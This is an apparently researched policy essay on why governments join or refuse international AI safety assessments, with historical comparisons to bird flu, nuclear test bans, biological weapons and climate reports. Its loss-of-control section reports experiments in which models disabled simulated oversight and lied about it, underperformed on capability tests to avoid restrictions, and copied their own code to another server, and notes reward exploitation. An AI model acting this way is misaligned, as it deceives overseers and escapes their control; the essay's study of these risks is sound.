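The evidence on hacking, though, changed between the two publications. Bengio and colleagues, whose review covers work published before December 2025, mention a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Seven months later, the United Nations report added newer results. A model had found a flaw that went unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In a test of whether AI agents can reproduce 1,507 known vulnerabilities, the best success rate had risen from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. The makers of the Firefox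 browser fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

Some of these figures come from the model's developer, and finding a flaw helps defenders as well as attackers. The Firefox bugs, for example, are now fixed. Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more. But an official who honestly believed in 2025 that AI was a mediocre hacker would have needed to revise that view by the following summer.

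### Where experts still disagree

An honest low estimate is easiest to defend for loss of control, meaning that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues write that the "likelihood, nature, and timing" of this risk remain uncertain. In their account, three conditions would have to hold together:

- AI systems would need the abilities to undermine control, such as deceiving the people who monitor them, carrying out long plans and surviving attempts to shut them down.
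- They would need a tendency to use those abilities against human intentions, either because somebody directed them to or because training had gone wrong.
- People would have to deploy them somewhere that mattered, with enough access and permission to do damage.

Suppose one official gives each of the three conditions a 30% chance, assuming each time that the earlier ones hold. Multiplying these chances gives a risk of about 3%. A colleague who gives each condition a 70% chance on the same assumption gets about 34%. Both have done the arithmetic correctly, and they may well have read the same studies.

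The studies are consistent with both higher and lower estimates of the risk. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. In other experiments, models did worse on tests of their abilities after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. When given the chance, at least one model copied to a new server what researchers had presented as its own code.

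A sceptic can answer that researchers built these situations to provoke such behaviour, and that the models often failed in basic ways. For example, they lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. Bengio and colleagues concluded that the systems they reviewed could not yet cause a loss of control. The UN Panel sounds more worried, writing that the risk grows significantly as people give AI systems more freedom to act, and that current oversight cannot adequately manage it.

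Officials who think the risks are small have reason to doubt their estimates. Early evidence suggests that more capable systems are better at exploiting mistakes in the feedback they receive during training. If unwanted behaviour increases with ability, anyone who estimates its likelihood from today's weaker models will probably put it too low.

The evidence on biological weapons is also open to dispute. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. A government can take this lack of evidence as a warning or as a reason not to worry. The United Nations report finds that AI is lowering the expertise a person needs, but lists the extent of the danger among the questions on which the Panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions. A novice would also need materials and a laboratory, and researchers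 do not know how much of an obstacle these remain.

Economists disagree about how AI affects jobs. Research in the United States and Denmark found no link between an occupation's exposure to AI and its overall employment, but other studies found falling employment among young workers in the most exposed occupations. Some economists expect new jobs to make up for lost ones, while others think that wages and employment would fall sharply if AI came to outperform people at nearly every task.

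The Report's own contributors also disagree on these questions. Its senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could cause human extinction, and Arvind Narayanan. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, one of the Report's writers, have argued that AI should be treated as a normal technology whose effects will take decades to arrive. A government that agrees with Narayanan can cite a serious scientist, but it would have a much harder time finding one who denies that AI helps hackers.

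### The cost of waiting for clear evidence

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" to explain why uncertainty, which is often a good reason to wait, may be a poor one with AI. AI changes quickly, while evidence about its effects takes time to collect. A government that acts too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

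The United Nations puts the second half of the dilemma more starkly in its summary of the Panel's findings, saying that clear proof may arrive only after the chance to use it has passed. António Guterres went further when he launched the preliminary report in July 2026, telling governments not to wait and saying, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). He was giving policy advice, which the Panel had avoided, and he left out the many questions that the Panel had said science cannot yet answer.

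A sceptical government could object to this reasoning because proof may come too late for almost any feared technology, and a state that acted on every such fear would ban a great deal. The objection has some force against strict rules, which do harm if the fear turns out to be wrong, but much less against gathering evidence. The UN Panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", and most of the responses it suggests are better ways of gathering evidence: harder tests, methods for looking inside models, monitoring after release and reports of incidents. A government with a low estimate of the risks can consistently support all of these and oppose regulation.

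### Why public statements don't measure belief

Officials choose their words for an audience. When Trump wrote his September posts, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and more favoured pausing the development of more advanced models than opposed it, according to a Politico poll cited by Townhall. He accused the Democrats of stoking the panic. In November, Democrats won races in Nevada, Texas and Ohio after campaigning against data centres and promising closer regulation. Days later, in a post quoted in The Daily Beast's *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to ‘Foolish’ Leaders*, he said he was "100% in favor" of AI and blamed the voters in those races for a fall in the stock market.

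A hall full of people who build and fund AI also heard the phone call on 14 September. The New Republic, which is hostile to Trump, points out that his financial disclosures show purchases of technology shares worth millions of dollars, including Nvidia and Microsoft. This gives him a motive to play down the danger, but people who own shares in a technology often sincerely believe in it.

His wording also changed faster than the evidence did. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. By the end of the month he and the heads of large technology companies had signed an agreement that provides for independent audits, and 1news.az reports that he had come to accept the need for some guardrails. He may have changed his mind in those two weeks. He may instead have believed all along that the danger was real and called it a hoax to keep the boom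 going, or believed it was not real and promised audits to calm the public.

Alarming statements need the same caution. When Xi speaks of keeping AI under human control, he reassures countries uneasy about powerful foreign technology and gives up nothing. Guterres, who wants a larger role for the UN in governing AI, has a reason to stress dangers that cross borders. American officials who warn about AI-assisted weapons are also making a case for staying ahead of China. They may all be sincere, but they would probably say much the same things if they weren't.

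## Why do states join?

The International AI Safety Report and the UN Panel's findings are public, so a ministry that only wants the information need not nominate an expert, lend out its staff or put the country's name to anything. Yet 29 states backed the second edition of the Report, and the Network still has all ten of its founding members. Many of these states joined for reasons other than fear of AI, so a state that stayed out is not necessarily complacent about the risks.

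### Free riding on a public report

In economics, a public good is something that everyone can use and that one person's use doesn't diminish. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues give a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as examples, and conclude, with reservations, that AI safety is one too. Knowledge about safety tends to spread, and its benefits cross borders. But the people, money and computers needed to produce it are scarce, and countries may keep some safety tools to themselves to protect their lead.

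The products of joint assessment fall into all four of the types that economists distinguish:

| Product | Does use leave less for others? | Can members shut outsiders out? | Type of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published report | No | No | Public good |
| Unpublished methods and results that members share | No | Yes | Club good |
| Test questions posted online | Yes, if developers train on them | No | Common good |
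| An institute's staff and computers | Yes | Yes | Private good |

NAAIMES advises evaluators that a model trained on a test's contents may score higher than it would on unseen questions, so a public test can become less useful over time as more models are trained on its questions.

Public goods are prone to free riding. Suppose a report costs 10 to produce and is worth 3 to each of ten states. If they split the cost equally, each pays 1. But a state that pays nothing still gets its 3 as long as the others go ahead. If they all reason this way, nobody pays and there is no report. The report can still be produced if one state values it enough to pay for all of it, for instance at 12. The economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member a privileged group. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might supply AI safety in this way, by setting standards that mainly serve their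 own interests but also benefit everyone else.

Free riding explains less about why states stay out of the International AI Safety Report than one might expect, because staying out saves them very little. Britain provides some of the secretariat, but most other backers contribute roughly the time of one adviser who comments on drafts. The United States did almost the reverse of free riding, since its officials commented on drafts and the government then gave up the credit.

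In return for this small contribution, members get things that readers don't. They have real influence in the Network because they write the test methods themselves, whereas the Report's writers can ignore an adviser's comments. Members can also draw on one another's expertise and see unpublished results. For example, the institutes that ran the third joint exercise must know which models they tested, but readers don't. Membership also brings standing, since a government with a respected institute is more likely to be listened to when bigger powers discuss AI. A state that has translated or marked a test for its partners can reasonably ask them for help later, or for a warning when one of their models does something alarming.

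### Joining to learn

On 22 September 2026, after Singapore endorsed the Finnish-Norwegian call for control of frontier models, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong gave his reasons for cooperating in a Facebook post quoted by The Straits Times. He said that Singapore wanted to use AI to benefit its people but had to guard against the risks. Because those risks cross borders, he wrote, effective safeguards "will require international cooperation".

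Singapore has enough good evaluators to help lead joint exercises. It led the second with Japan and Britain, and led half of the third, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). But its evaluators can't make a foreign company repair its model or delay a release, so Singapore needs the cooperation of the countries where the companies are based.

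Kenya had more to learn, and its part in the tests shows what a member can gain that someone who only reads the results can't. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes the members' roles in the joint exercises. In the second exercise, which tested safety across languages, Kenya's team marked the Kiswahili answers and wrote the Kiswahili analysis. In the third, it built new tasks and tools on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Only one other member that wasn't leading the exercise contributed new tasks. The automated judges in that exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and without speakers of those languages, the Network would have had less chance of catching their mistakes.

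If Kenya had stayed out of the testing, it could still have read the results, but it would have learned much less from them about how the models behave in Kenya. This is a weakness in the idea of free riding on test results.

This arrangement gave Kenya a say over what the Network tests, but probably less practice in running the tests. In every exercise, the lead institutes ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Some other members, including Australia, France and South Korea, also ran tests in the third exercise, but the paper doesn't name Kenya among them. As the paper notes, it is unclear from the documents whether Canada chose its role or had no alternative. The same doubt applies to Kenya.

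Australia joined the Network before it had an AI safety institute, and drew on researchers from its national science agency. It has since created an institute, and ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* describes a deal for it to exchange staff and research with UK AISI. Speaking of the risks, particularly in cybersecurity, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said, "No country can tackle that alone." He may well be right, but Britain also has more expertise to offer than Australia, and it gains influence when other countries come to it for help.

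### Joining to lead

British ministers are fairly open about wanting that influence. Britain became the Network's coordinator in December 2025, and Narayan said in the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the country would "lead from the front" and "shape the global future of AI". In April 2026 Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, proposed working with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada to help shape a technology that the United States and China dominate. According to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), she said many countries wanted to learn from UK AISI, which had just shown that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model could exploit security weaknesses.

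Britain has few companies that can compete with the American developers, so its testers are one of its better claims to a role in international decisions about AI. Its concern may still be sincere, since a government that fears AI-assisted hacking would want both a good institute and some influence over what other countries do. It is hard to tell from its speeches, because a government that cared only about influence might have made many of the same ones.

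France has relied more on invitations. Tanner and colleagues report that when it hosted the G7 summit in June 2026, it took the unprecedented step of seating AI executives with heads of government at a working lunch. They see this as a continuation of the strategy France began at the Paris summit of February 2025. The guests included Mistral AI, a French developer, so France probably had a commercial motive too. France also contributes technical work. Its evaluation institute, INESIA, wrote a paper for the Network on what evaluators should do first when they are short of time and computing resources. According to UK AISI's summary, INESIA advises evaluators to ask what decision the test will inform and which results would change it, and to begin with light tests that show whether a deeper one is worthwhile.

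Norway and Finland have no seats of their own in the Network, so drafting the September call gave them influence over the agenda that they otherwise lacked. The call cites recent cases of AI systems going rogue, as well as warnings from scientists and company executives. It also asks that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. Kenya, which endorsed the call, stood to gain from that access.

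### China's two motives

China nominated an adviser to the International AI Safety Report and voted for the UN Panel's members. Its July 2026 initiative to pool evaluation benchmarks came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry.

Some evidence suggests that states join out of concern about risk. Tanner and colleagues summarise a closed discussion in which participants noted that Chinese AI law uses the same broad risk categories as the international safety reports: misuse, malfunction and systemic risk. China is also working on domestic tests, which do less for its image abroad than taking part in international assessments. BIIA reports that a research centre under the industry ministry began recruiting companies and experts to build a safety benchmark because existing frameworks fell short. The concerns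 it mentions are data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), which a government can take very seriously without expecting a catastrophe.

There is at least as much evidence that states want to shape institutions. The World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, calls AI evaluation a "Core Hub for Global Competition and Governance". The Associated Press of Pakistan's *China, Eclipse Foundation sign AI evaluation deal aimed at Europe* reports another Chinese evaluation project, with an open-source software foundation. China also proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization, which participants in the closed discussion thought was more about appearances than clear commitments. They noted that it had no Western signatories and few African ones.

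A country that supplies the standard tests helps decide what counts as a good model, which would be useful if its companies want to sell or give away their models abroad. This motive explains the CAICT initiative at least as well as fear of AI does. A pool of benchmarks could test for dangerous abilities or, just as easily, for ordinary ones such as answering questions in Portuguese.

The participants disagreed about how seriously Beijing takes the worst outcomes. Some expected Chinese policymakers to worry about catastrophe only once they saw evidence of AI that matched humans in all areas. Others thought that recent American actions and new frontier models had already begun to change the policymakers' minds. China's participation doesn't show which view is right, because China can back a review of published research without exposing any of its models, and it can decide how much openness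 to require in an initiative it launches itself.

### Why is the United States still in the Network?

On 12 February 2026 the United States voted against the UN Panel's members, partly because it feared authoritarian influence. The next day NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) gave much the same fear as a reason to take part in the Network, saying that American participation aimed to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because the United States helped to found the Network and China has no seat in it.

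By then the word "safety" had disappeared from the names of both the Network and the American institute. A string of bodies changed their names in this period:

| Date | Old name | New name |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | UK AI Safety Institute | UK AI Security Institute |
| June 2025 | US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| December 2025 | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |
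| 2026 | NIST's AI Safety Consortium | NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium |
| After September 2026 | CAISI | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |

The American institute nearly kept "safety" in its name. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported the planned name on 29 May 2025, but days later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced a different one. The institute also narrowly avoided major budget cuts that year. Its latest name change has less to do with safety and follows an order from President Trump. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

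The institute changed more than its name in 2025, but how much more is disputed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, reports the view that its core mission continues under the new name. Carvao (2025) sees a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness.

The institute's instructions support both of them. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complains of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". But he also tells CAISI to test for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", which are among the gravest dangers people associate with AI. The word "demonstrable" probably matters more than the missing "safety". An official could easily decide that loss of control isn't demonstrable,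 since the evidence for it comes mainly from staged experiments.

In practice, the testing continued. CAISI agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 to evaluate their models before release, and it assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the renamed consortium still has groups working on risks and impacts and on chemical and biological security. However, a June 2026 executive order on early government access to frontier models gave the lead to the Treasury and two security agencies, and only a consultative role to NIST.

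CAISI has a more combative job abroad. Lutnick's statement instructs it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to ensure "US dominance of international AI standards". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats these duties with "SI" in place of "AI". This mandate to influence what other countries do gives the center a good reason to attend a meeting about test methods even if it expects to learn nothing there.

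The United States has used its membership to shape shared guidance. CAISI hosted the Network's members in San Diego in December 2025, and NIST says their consensus reflects much of its own work, including draft guidance on automated tests. NAAIMES later based its first guidance document on existing publications, "most notably" that American draft, and repeatedly refers readers to it. Nine other members have therefore endorsed a document that relies heavily on American methods. This resembles Olson's privileged group, in which a strong member provides something useful to everyone because it benefits from doing so.

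The United States contributes much less to the joint tests. It missed the third exercise, and neither the Australian government's page nor *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) lists it as a participant in the second. The Trump administration may not be responsible for the absence from the second exercise. The Australian page is dated 10 February 2025, three weeks after Trump took office, so the exercise probably began under President Biden.

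The changed terms may have helped keep the United States in the Network, whose scope certainly moved in a direction that suited CAISI. In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024), the founders promised to help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI, and planned shared approaches to interpreting tests. The guidance of July 2026 covers trust and adoption but leaves out interpretation. It also excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in certain ways. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members had not settled after San Diego whether evaluators should use "risk models", which explain how the trait being measured could lead to real-world harm.

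The new terms may not have been decisive. The United States had already stayed in the Network under its old name for more than ten months of Trump's second term. Britain dropped "safety" from its own institute's name before the United States did, so it may also have wanted the Network's name changed. The British government attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and neither its announcement nor NIST's mentions an American demand. The United States also signed the Delhi declaration, which used the word "safe". The new name and narrower scope probably made staying more comfortable, but the chance to write the standards may have been reason enough to stay.

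### How much does joining reveal about concern?

Suppose two governments each value the standing that comes with membership at 2. One fears an AI disaster and values better evidence about the risk at 10, while the other thinks AI is harmless and values the evidence at 0. If the burden of joining is 1, both join, and an outsider learns nothing about what either believes. If the burden is 5, only the worried government joins.

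Most of what states have joined so far is closer to the first case. The 117 states that voted for the UN Panel's members gave up almost nothing by doing so, and those that signed in Delhi gave up little more. Some states also give up more than others by the same act. Most of the 117 have no frontier developer or lead to protect, so their support doesn't show that they would accept the sacrifices the United States fears. Membership of the Network doesn't prove that the United States is worried either, since it can help write the test methods and skip the tests.

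The work of Kenya's annotators and Britain's testers is better evidence of concern, because it takes skilled people a long time and wins little publicity. But it also served both countries' interests, since Kenya got tests that suit its own languages and risks, and Britain got a leading role in a field where it would otherwise have had a much smaller one.

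## What did refusals in other fields turn out to mean?

In other fields, states have refused joint assessment or inspection of dangers they took seriously. The four disputes below are old enough that we now have some evidence about the reasons governments gave. They are not a random sample, so they can't show how often a refusal has an innocent explanation.

| Dispute | What was offered | Who declined | Reason given |
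|---|---|---|---|
| Bird flu, from 2007 | Sharing virus samples through the World Health Organization (WHO) | Indonesia | Companies used the samples to make vaccines it could not afford |
| Nuclear test ban, 1958–63 | Inspections at the sites of suspicious tremors | Soviet Union | Inspectors would spy, and distant instruments were enough |
| Biological weapons, 2001 | A binding protocol, with declarations and visits | United States | It would expose secrets and fail to catch cheats |
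| Climate, 2018 | A text to "welcome" a scientific report on 1.5°C of warming | United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia, Kuwait | In the American version, "welcome" would mean "endorse" |

### A refusal with a price

WHO ran a network through which countries shared flu virus samples. Irwin explains that researchers need these samples to track how a virus changes, judge pandemic risk and develop vaccines. So when Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1, a deadly bird flu, it withheld evidence from a joint risk assessment.

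Indonesia's government could hardly have overlooked the danger. The American Society of International Law cites WHO figures of 81 human cases and 63 deaths there by 16 February 2007, more deaths than in any other country.

Indonesia objected to how its H5N1 samples were used after it shared them. According to *The 2011 Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework*, WHO passed them to companies that developed and patented vaccines, which the Indonesian authorities could not buy. CIDRAP News' *Indonesia details reasons for withholding H5N1 viruses* (2008) describes an article in which Indonesian officials also accused laboratories of passing on samples without the supplying country's permission. The officials cited a March 2005 WHO statement that its reference laboratories should not do this.

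Elbe, a researcher at the University of Sussex, argues that fear of the virus helped cause the dispute. Governments rushed to secure scarce drugs and vaccines. Some developing countries expected to miss out, so they began to ask what they gained from sharing samples. On this account, a higher estimate of the risk made cooperation harder.

Our World Is Not for Sale, a campaign network, cites a Jakarta Post report implying that Indonesia would resume sharing viruses only once a fair system gave developing countries access to vaccines. WHO's members negotiated such a system, and the framework they completed in 2011 gave sharing benefits the same standing as sharing viruses.

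It is less clear when Indonesia resumed sharing samples. Hameiri (2014), in *Avian influenza, ‘viral sovereignty’, and the politics of health security in Indonesia*, dates the health minister's announcement to December 2006. Fidler (2008), in *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*, writes that Indonesia withheld samples "for much of 2007", but its officials were still defending a refusal in July 2008. The new terms may not have been the only reason its policy changed. Even so, Indonesia had set conditions that other governments could meet, and a government looking for an excuse would have done better to set impossible ones.

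### Soviet inspectors and Soviet seismologists

Between 1958 and 1963 the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. An explosion in the air scatters radioactive debris, but a deep underground one may be detectable only through seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. The West wanted inspectors to visit the sites of tremors that instruments couldn't identify. According to TIME's *Inspection*, the Soviets replied that they would never allow foreigners to prowl around Russian territory. Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, added that Western instruments could already detect blasts thousands of miles away.

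Soviet scientists still worked on the problem. In the summer of 1958 they met Western experts in Geneva, and both sides recommended a network of 160 to 170 listening posts on land (Richards and Zavales, 1996, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*). The system they agreed on even provided for inspecting suspect sites (Scoville, *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*). But they did not settle who would order an inspection. The West wanted every suspicious unidentified event to lead to one, while the Soviets wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member.

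The diplomats then bargained over the number of inspections. In March 1961 the United States asked for 20 a year in the Soviet Union, and the Soviets offered three. During 1962 the Soviets went back to refusing any. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* describes a letter of 19 December 1962 in which Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, gave up his absolute opposition. But he would accept only two or three inspections, and President Kennedy wanted eight to ten. The treaty of 1963 banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but it allowed underground tests and provided for no inspectors. The nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades.

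Later research supports Gromyko's technical argument. In 1959 Carl Romney, a seismologist for the US Air Force, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. Richards and Zavales put the real number at about zero. They conclude that by the late 1960s seismology had reached the standard that Washington wanted in 1963.

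Nobody could have been sure of this during the talks. When the experts first met, they had only one underground nuclear test to study. In December 1961, seismologists' readings placed an American explosion about 130 kilometres underground, when its real depth was about 350 metres. Under the criteria the Soviets had proposed, it would have counted as an earthquake.

### What were the Soviets hiding?

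Fear of spies is harder to assess as a reason for refusing, because a government hiding wrongdoing would give the same reason as one that only objects to being spied on. The Soviet Union seems to have had different things to hide at different times.

In 1955 the Soviet Union rejected Open Skies, President Eisenhower's first proposal for mutual surveillance flights. Khrushchev's son recalls in *The Day We Shot Down the U-2* that the refusal made the other powers suspect the country was hiding something very dangerous. In his account, his father was hiding weakness, because he feared that the West might attack if it learned how poorly armed the country was. This is a son's recollection, and it isn't about test inspections, but it is consistent with the Soviet Union having only four intercontinental missiles in 1961.

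By 1961 the Soviet Union was hiding preparations for new nuclear tests. On 27 July Khrushchev told an American envoy that verification should go with staged disarmament, according to a Russian archive record in the Wilson Center's *Continuation of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961). Five weeks later the Soviet Union ended a testing pause of almost three years and began its most extensive series yet. Richards and Zavales write that the series had obviously been in preparation for some time, and an American panel concluded that much of the early research took place during the pause.

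None of the four cases is a proven example of a refusal that hid a forbidden programme. The 1961 preparations come closest, but the pause applied only to tests. Inspectors investigating tremors might also have missed the preparations.

In the 1980s the United States was too suspicious of Soviet nuclear tests, accusing the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of a 1974 treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. The accusation depended on estimating a bomb's power from the size of the tremor, and that relationship varies with the rock. In 1960 American experts thought a magnitude 4.75 tremor meant a bomb of 19 or 20 kilotons. According to later data, it meant about 10 kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 at the main Soviet site, where the rock carries the waves better. The United States had a clear warning in 1965, when it exploded an 80-kiloton device in Alaska and the Nevada formula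 gave an estimate of 300 kilotons.

*The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) finds that the corrected Soviet results were consistent with compliance. A few tests still appeared to exceed 150 kilotons, but only by as much as random error would explain. The paper argues that opponents of a test ban misrepresented the remaining uncertainty as a fatal flaw in seismic monitoring because they wanted to continue testing. Paine was not neutral, since he worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American campaign group that favoured limits on testing. But the Soviet Union did stop testing for 19 months from August 1985 and offered to make the halt permanent if the United States joined, which the Reagan administration declined to do.

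The scientists were by then cooperating more closely than their governments. The NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) describes an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around each country's main test site. The Los Angeles Times' *Joint Effort Aimed at Showing Verification* (1986) called the Soviet approval unprecedented. *The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests* (Amramina and Pilipenko, 2018) reports that the teams recorded chemical explosions of known size near both sites and showed that they could detect, locate and measure underground blasts. It also concludes that the United States had wrongly accused the Soviet Union of breaking the limit.

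The Soviet leadership had changed since the 1960s, so its openness in 1986 doesn't show that Khrushchev's fear of spies was insincere. But the two periods do show that an objection about measurement is, on its own, weak evidence of the objector's motives. In 1959 an American official could honestly doubt that seismology was good enough to verify a test ban, but by the mid-1980s much the same doubt was useful to people who opposed a ban for other reasons.

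### Protecting secrets from inspectors who might find nothing

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no system for checking that states comply. According to Whitehair and Brugger, in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, its members had been negotiating a binding protocol to add one since 1995 when the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. The United States acknowledged the danger even as it refused the checks. Mahley, who led the American delegation, called the threat from such weapons "both real and growing" in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001).

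His main argument was that inspections work for chemical weapons but not for biological ones. A limited number of recognisable plants make the ingredients of chemical weapons, so states can list them and inspectors can visit them all regularly. But almost any sizeable biological laboratory could be diverted to weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands. Under the draft, states would declare only some of their sites, and inspectors would visit only some of those.

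If states declared one site in ten and inspectors visited one in ten of those each year, inspectors would see 1% of the relevant sites annually, and a cheating state could put its weapons work in the other 99%. These invented numbers illustrate what Mahley called "twice-removed randomness". He also expected most visits to take place in the countries least likely to cheat.

He argued that the risks were much more certain than the benefits. The United States had the most extensive biodefence programme that any participant had described, and visits could reveal its secrets. An inspector could also learn a company's production capacity, and so the size of its market, or see how it had arranged its equipment. A company that covered things up to prevent this might look guilty.

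Much of this supports taking the American reasons at face value. Mahley traced the objections to the first sessions in 1995, and his government did not reject inspectors in general, since it supported the inspection system for chemical weapons.

Other governments weighed the same draft differently. Pearson, Dando and Sims count more than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states in favour of using it as the basis for a decision (*Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*). According to the introduction to Mahley's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), another witness, Leonard, accepted at a House hearing two weeks before the rejection that the protocol was imperfect but thought that completing it would make the United States safer. The supporters were probably less united than the count suggests, since Mahley quotes a demand at the talks to dissolve export controls once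 the protocol took effect. Because the United States refused, some of them may have avoided having to reveal their own reluctance.

Rissanen (2001), in *United States Rejects Protocol*, points out that the United States rejected both the draft and further efforts to negotiate such an agreement. Unlike Indonesia, it named no change to the text that would bring it back. Mahley said no change could, and promised new ideas instead.

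There is no good public evidence that the United States was hiding a forbidden weapons programme, though a suspicious outsider could have concluded that from its refusal. The protocol would have let inspectors look, but if Mahley was right about their chances of finding one, a clean result would have proved little. His stated reasons are therefore plausible but only partly checked. They would apply much better to a joint test of secret AI models than to a review of published research.

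### "Welcome" or "note"?

In 2018, countries disagreed over how to receive a climate report, a dispute that had nothing to do with secrets. The Paris climate conference had asked in 2015 for a study of 1.5°C of warming, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2018). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, accepted the report in October 2018. That December, at UN talks in Katowice, Poland, almost every country wanted to "welcome" it. Climate Home News' *Climate science on 1.5C erased at UN talks* reports that the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait, all big oil and gas producers, insisted that the meeting only "note" the findings. The delegates argued for two and a half hours without agreement, and Carbon Brief's *COP24* reports that they had to postpone the matter.

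The State Department said it would note the IPCC report and thank the scientists, but that welcoming it "would denote endorsement", according to the Inquirer's *200 countries in climate summit ‘welcome’ scientific report*. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Great Expectations, Low Execution* (2019) quotes the American delegation's reminder that it had said much the same in October, when the IPCC approved the report's summary.

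None of the four could stop anyone from reading the report, and changing the verb could affect only the political weight of its findings, not the findings themselves. According to the newspaper article reposted in Lethal Heating's *Country accused of tacitly supporting oil allies’ rejection of the latest science*, the report warned that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require cutting greenhouse gas emissions by about 45% by 2030. Endorsing that finding is expensive for governments that earn money from oil and gas. They were most likely objecting to the policy the report would support.

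The evidence for this is strongest for Saudi Arabia, which had also tried, with a few other oil exporters, to weaken the report itself, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation. No private papers from the four governments are available to confirm their motives. Some of their officials may also have doubted the science, which is compatible with wanting to protect an oil industry. Critics took Australia's silence during the debate as tacit support for the four, although silence is hardly enough to identify a motive.

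Of the four cases, this one most resembles the American decision to comment on drafts of the International AI Safety Report and then withhold the country's name, since in both a government refused to endorse a report but still had access to the evidence. It also fits the explanation that governments refuse because they fear findings will lead to restraint. An important difference is that governments approve the summary of an IPCC report, so a reluctant one can stay in the process and bargain over the wording. The AI report's writers can ignore governments' comments, so a government that dislikes the text has little to withhold except its name.

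### How far do these cases apply to AI?

In the test-ban talks, governments owned the bombs and the test sites, and the Soviet leadership could let American seismologists in by giving an order. Most frontier AI models, by contrast, are built by private companies. These companies can review a scientific report that their government won't back, or give a foreign institute early access to a model unless their government stops them. A government may also join a joint test without having a model of its own to offer. A state's refusal is therefore a weaker sign of what outsiders can learn than it was in the nuclear case. The biological weapons talks are a better guide, because Mahley was protecting companies' secrets as well as the government's.

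AI also changes too quickly for the slow solutions that ended some of these disputes. The new flu framework came more than four years after Indonesia's refusal. The text of a comprehensive test ban came in 1996, 33 years after the limited ban. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) traces the technical trials that an expert group in Geneva ran in between. If the length of the software tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every four to seven months for four years, which is doubtful, it would grow by a factor of between about 100 and 4,000. A state that stayed out for good reasons at the start of those four years could not assume that the reasons still held at the end. Nor could an outsider use a minister's explanation from two years ago as evidence of what the government thinks now.

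The comparison with nuclear testing is weakest on measurement. Seismologists argued for decades about how to estimate a test's yield from its tremors, but they were all studying the same physical event. The waves from a large explosion crossed borders, so rival countries could record them without permission. A dangerous ability in an unreleased AI model produces no such signal. Evaluators need access to the model, and even then the score depends on how they test it.

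Gromyko could tell the West to rely on its own instruments, and eventually the West mostly could. But a government that keeps its companies' unreleased models out of joint tests can't honestly give other countries the same advice.

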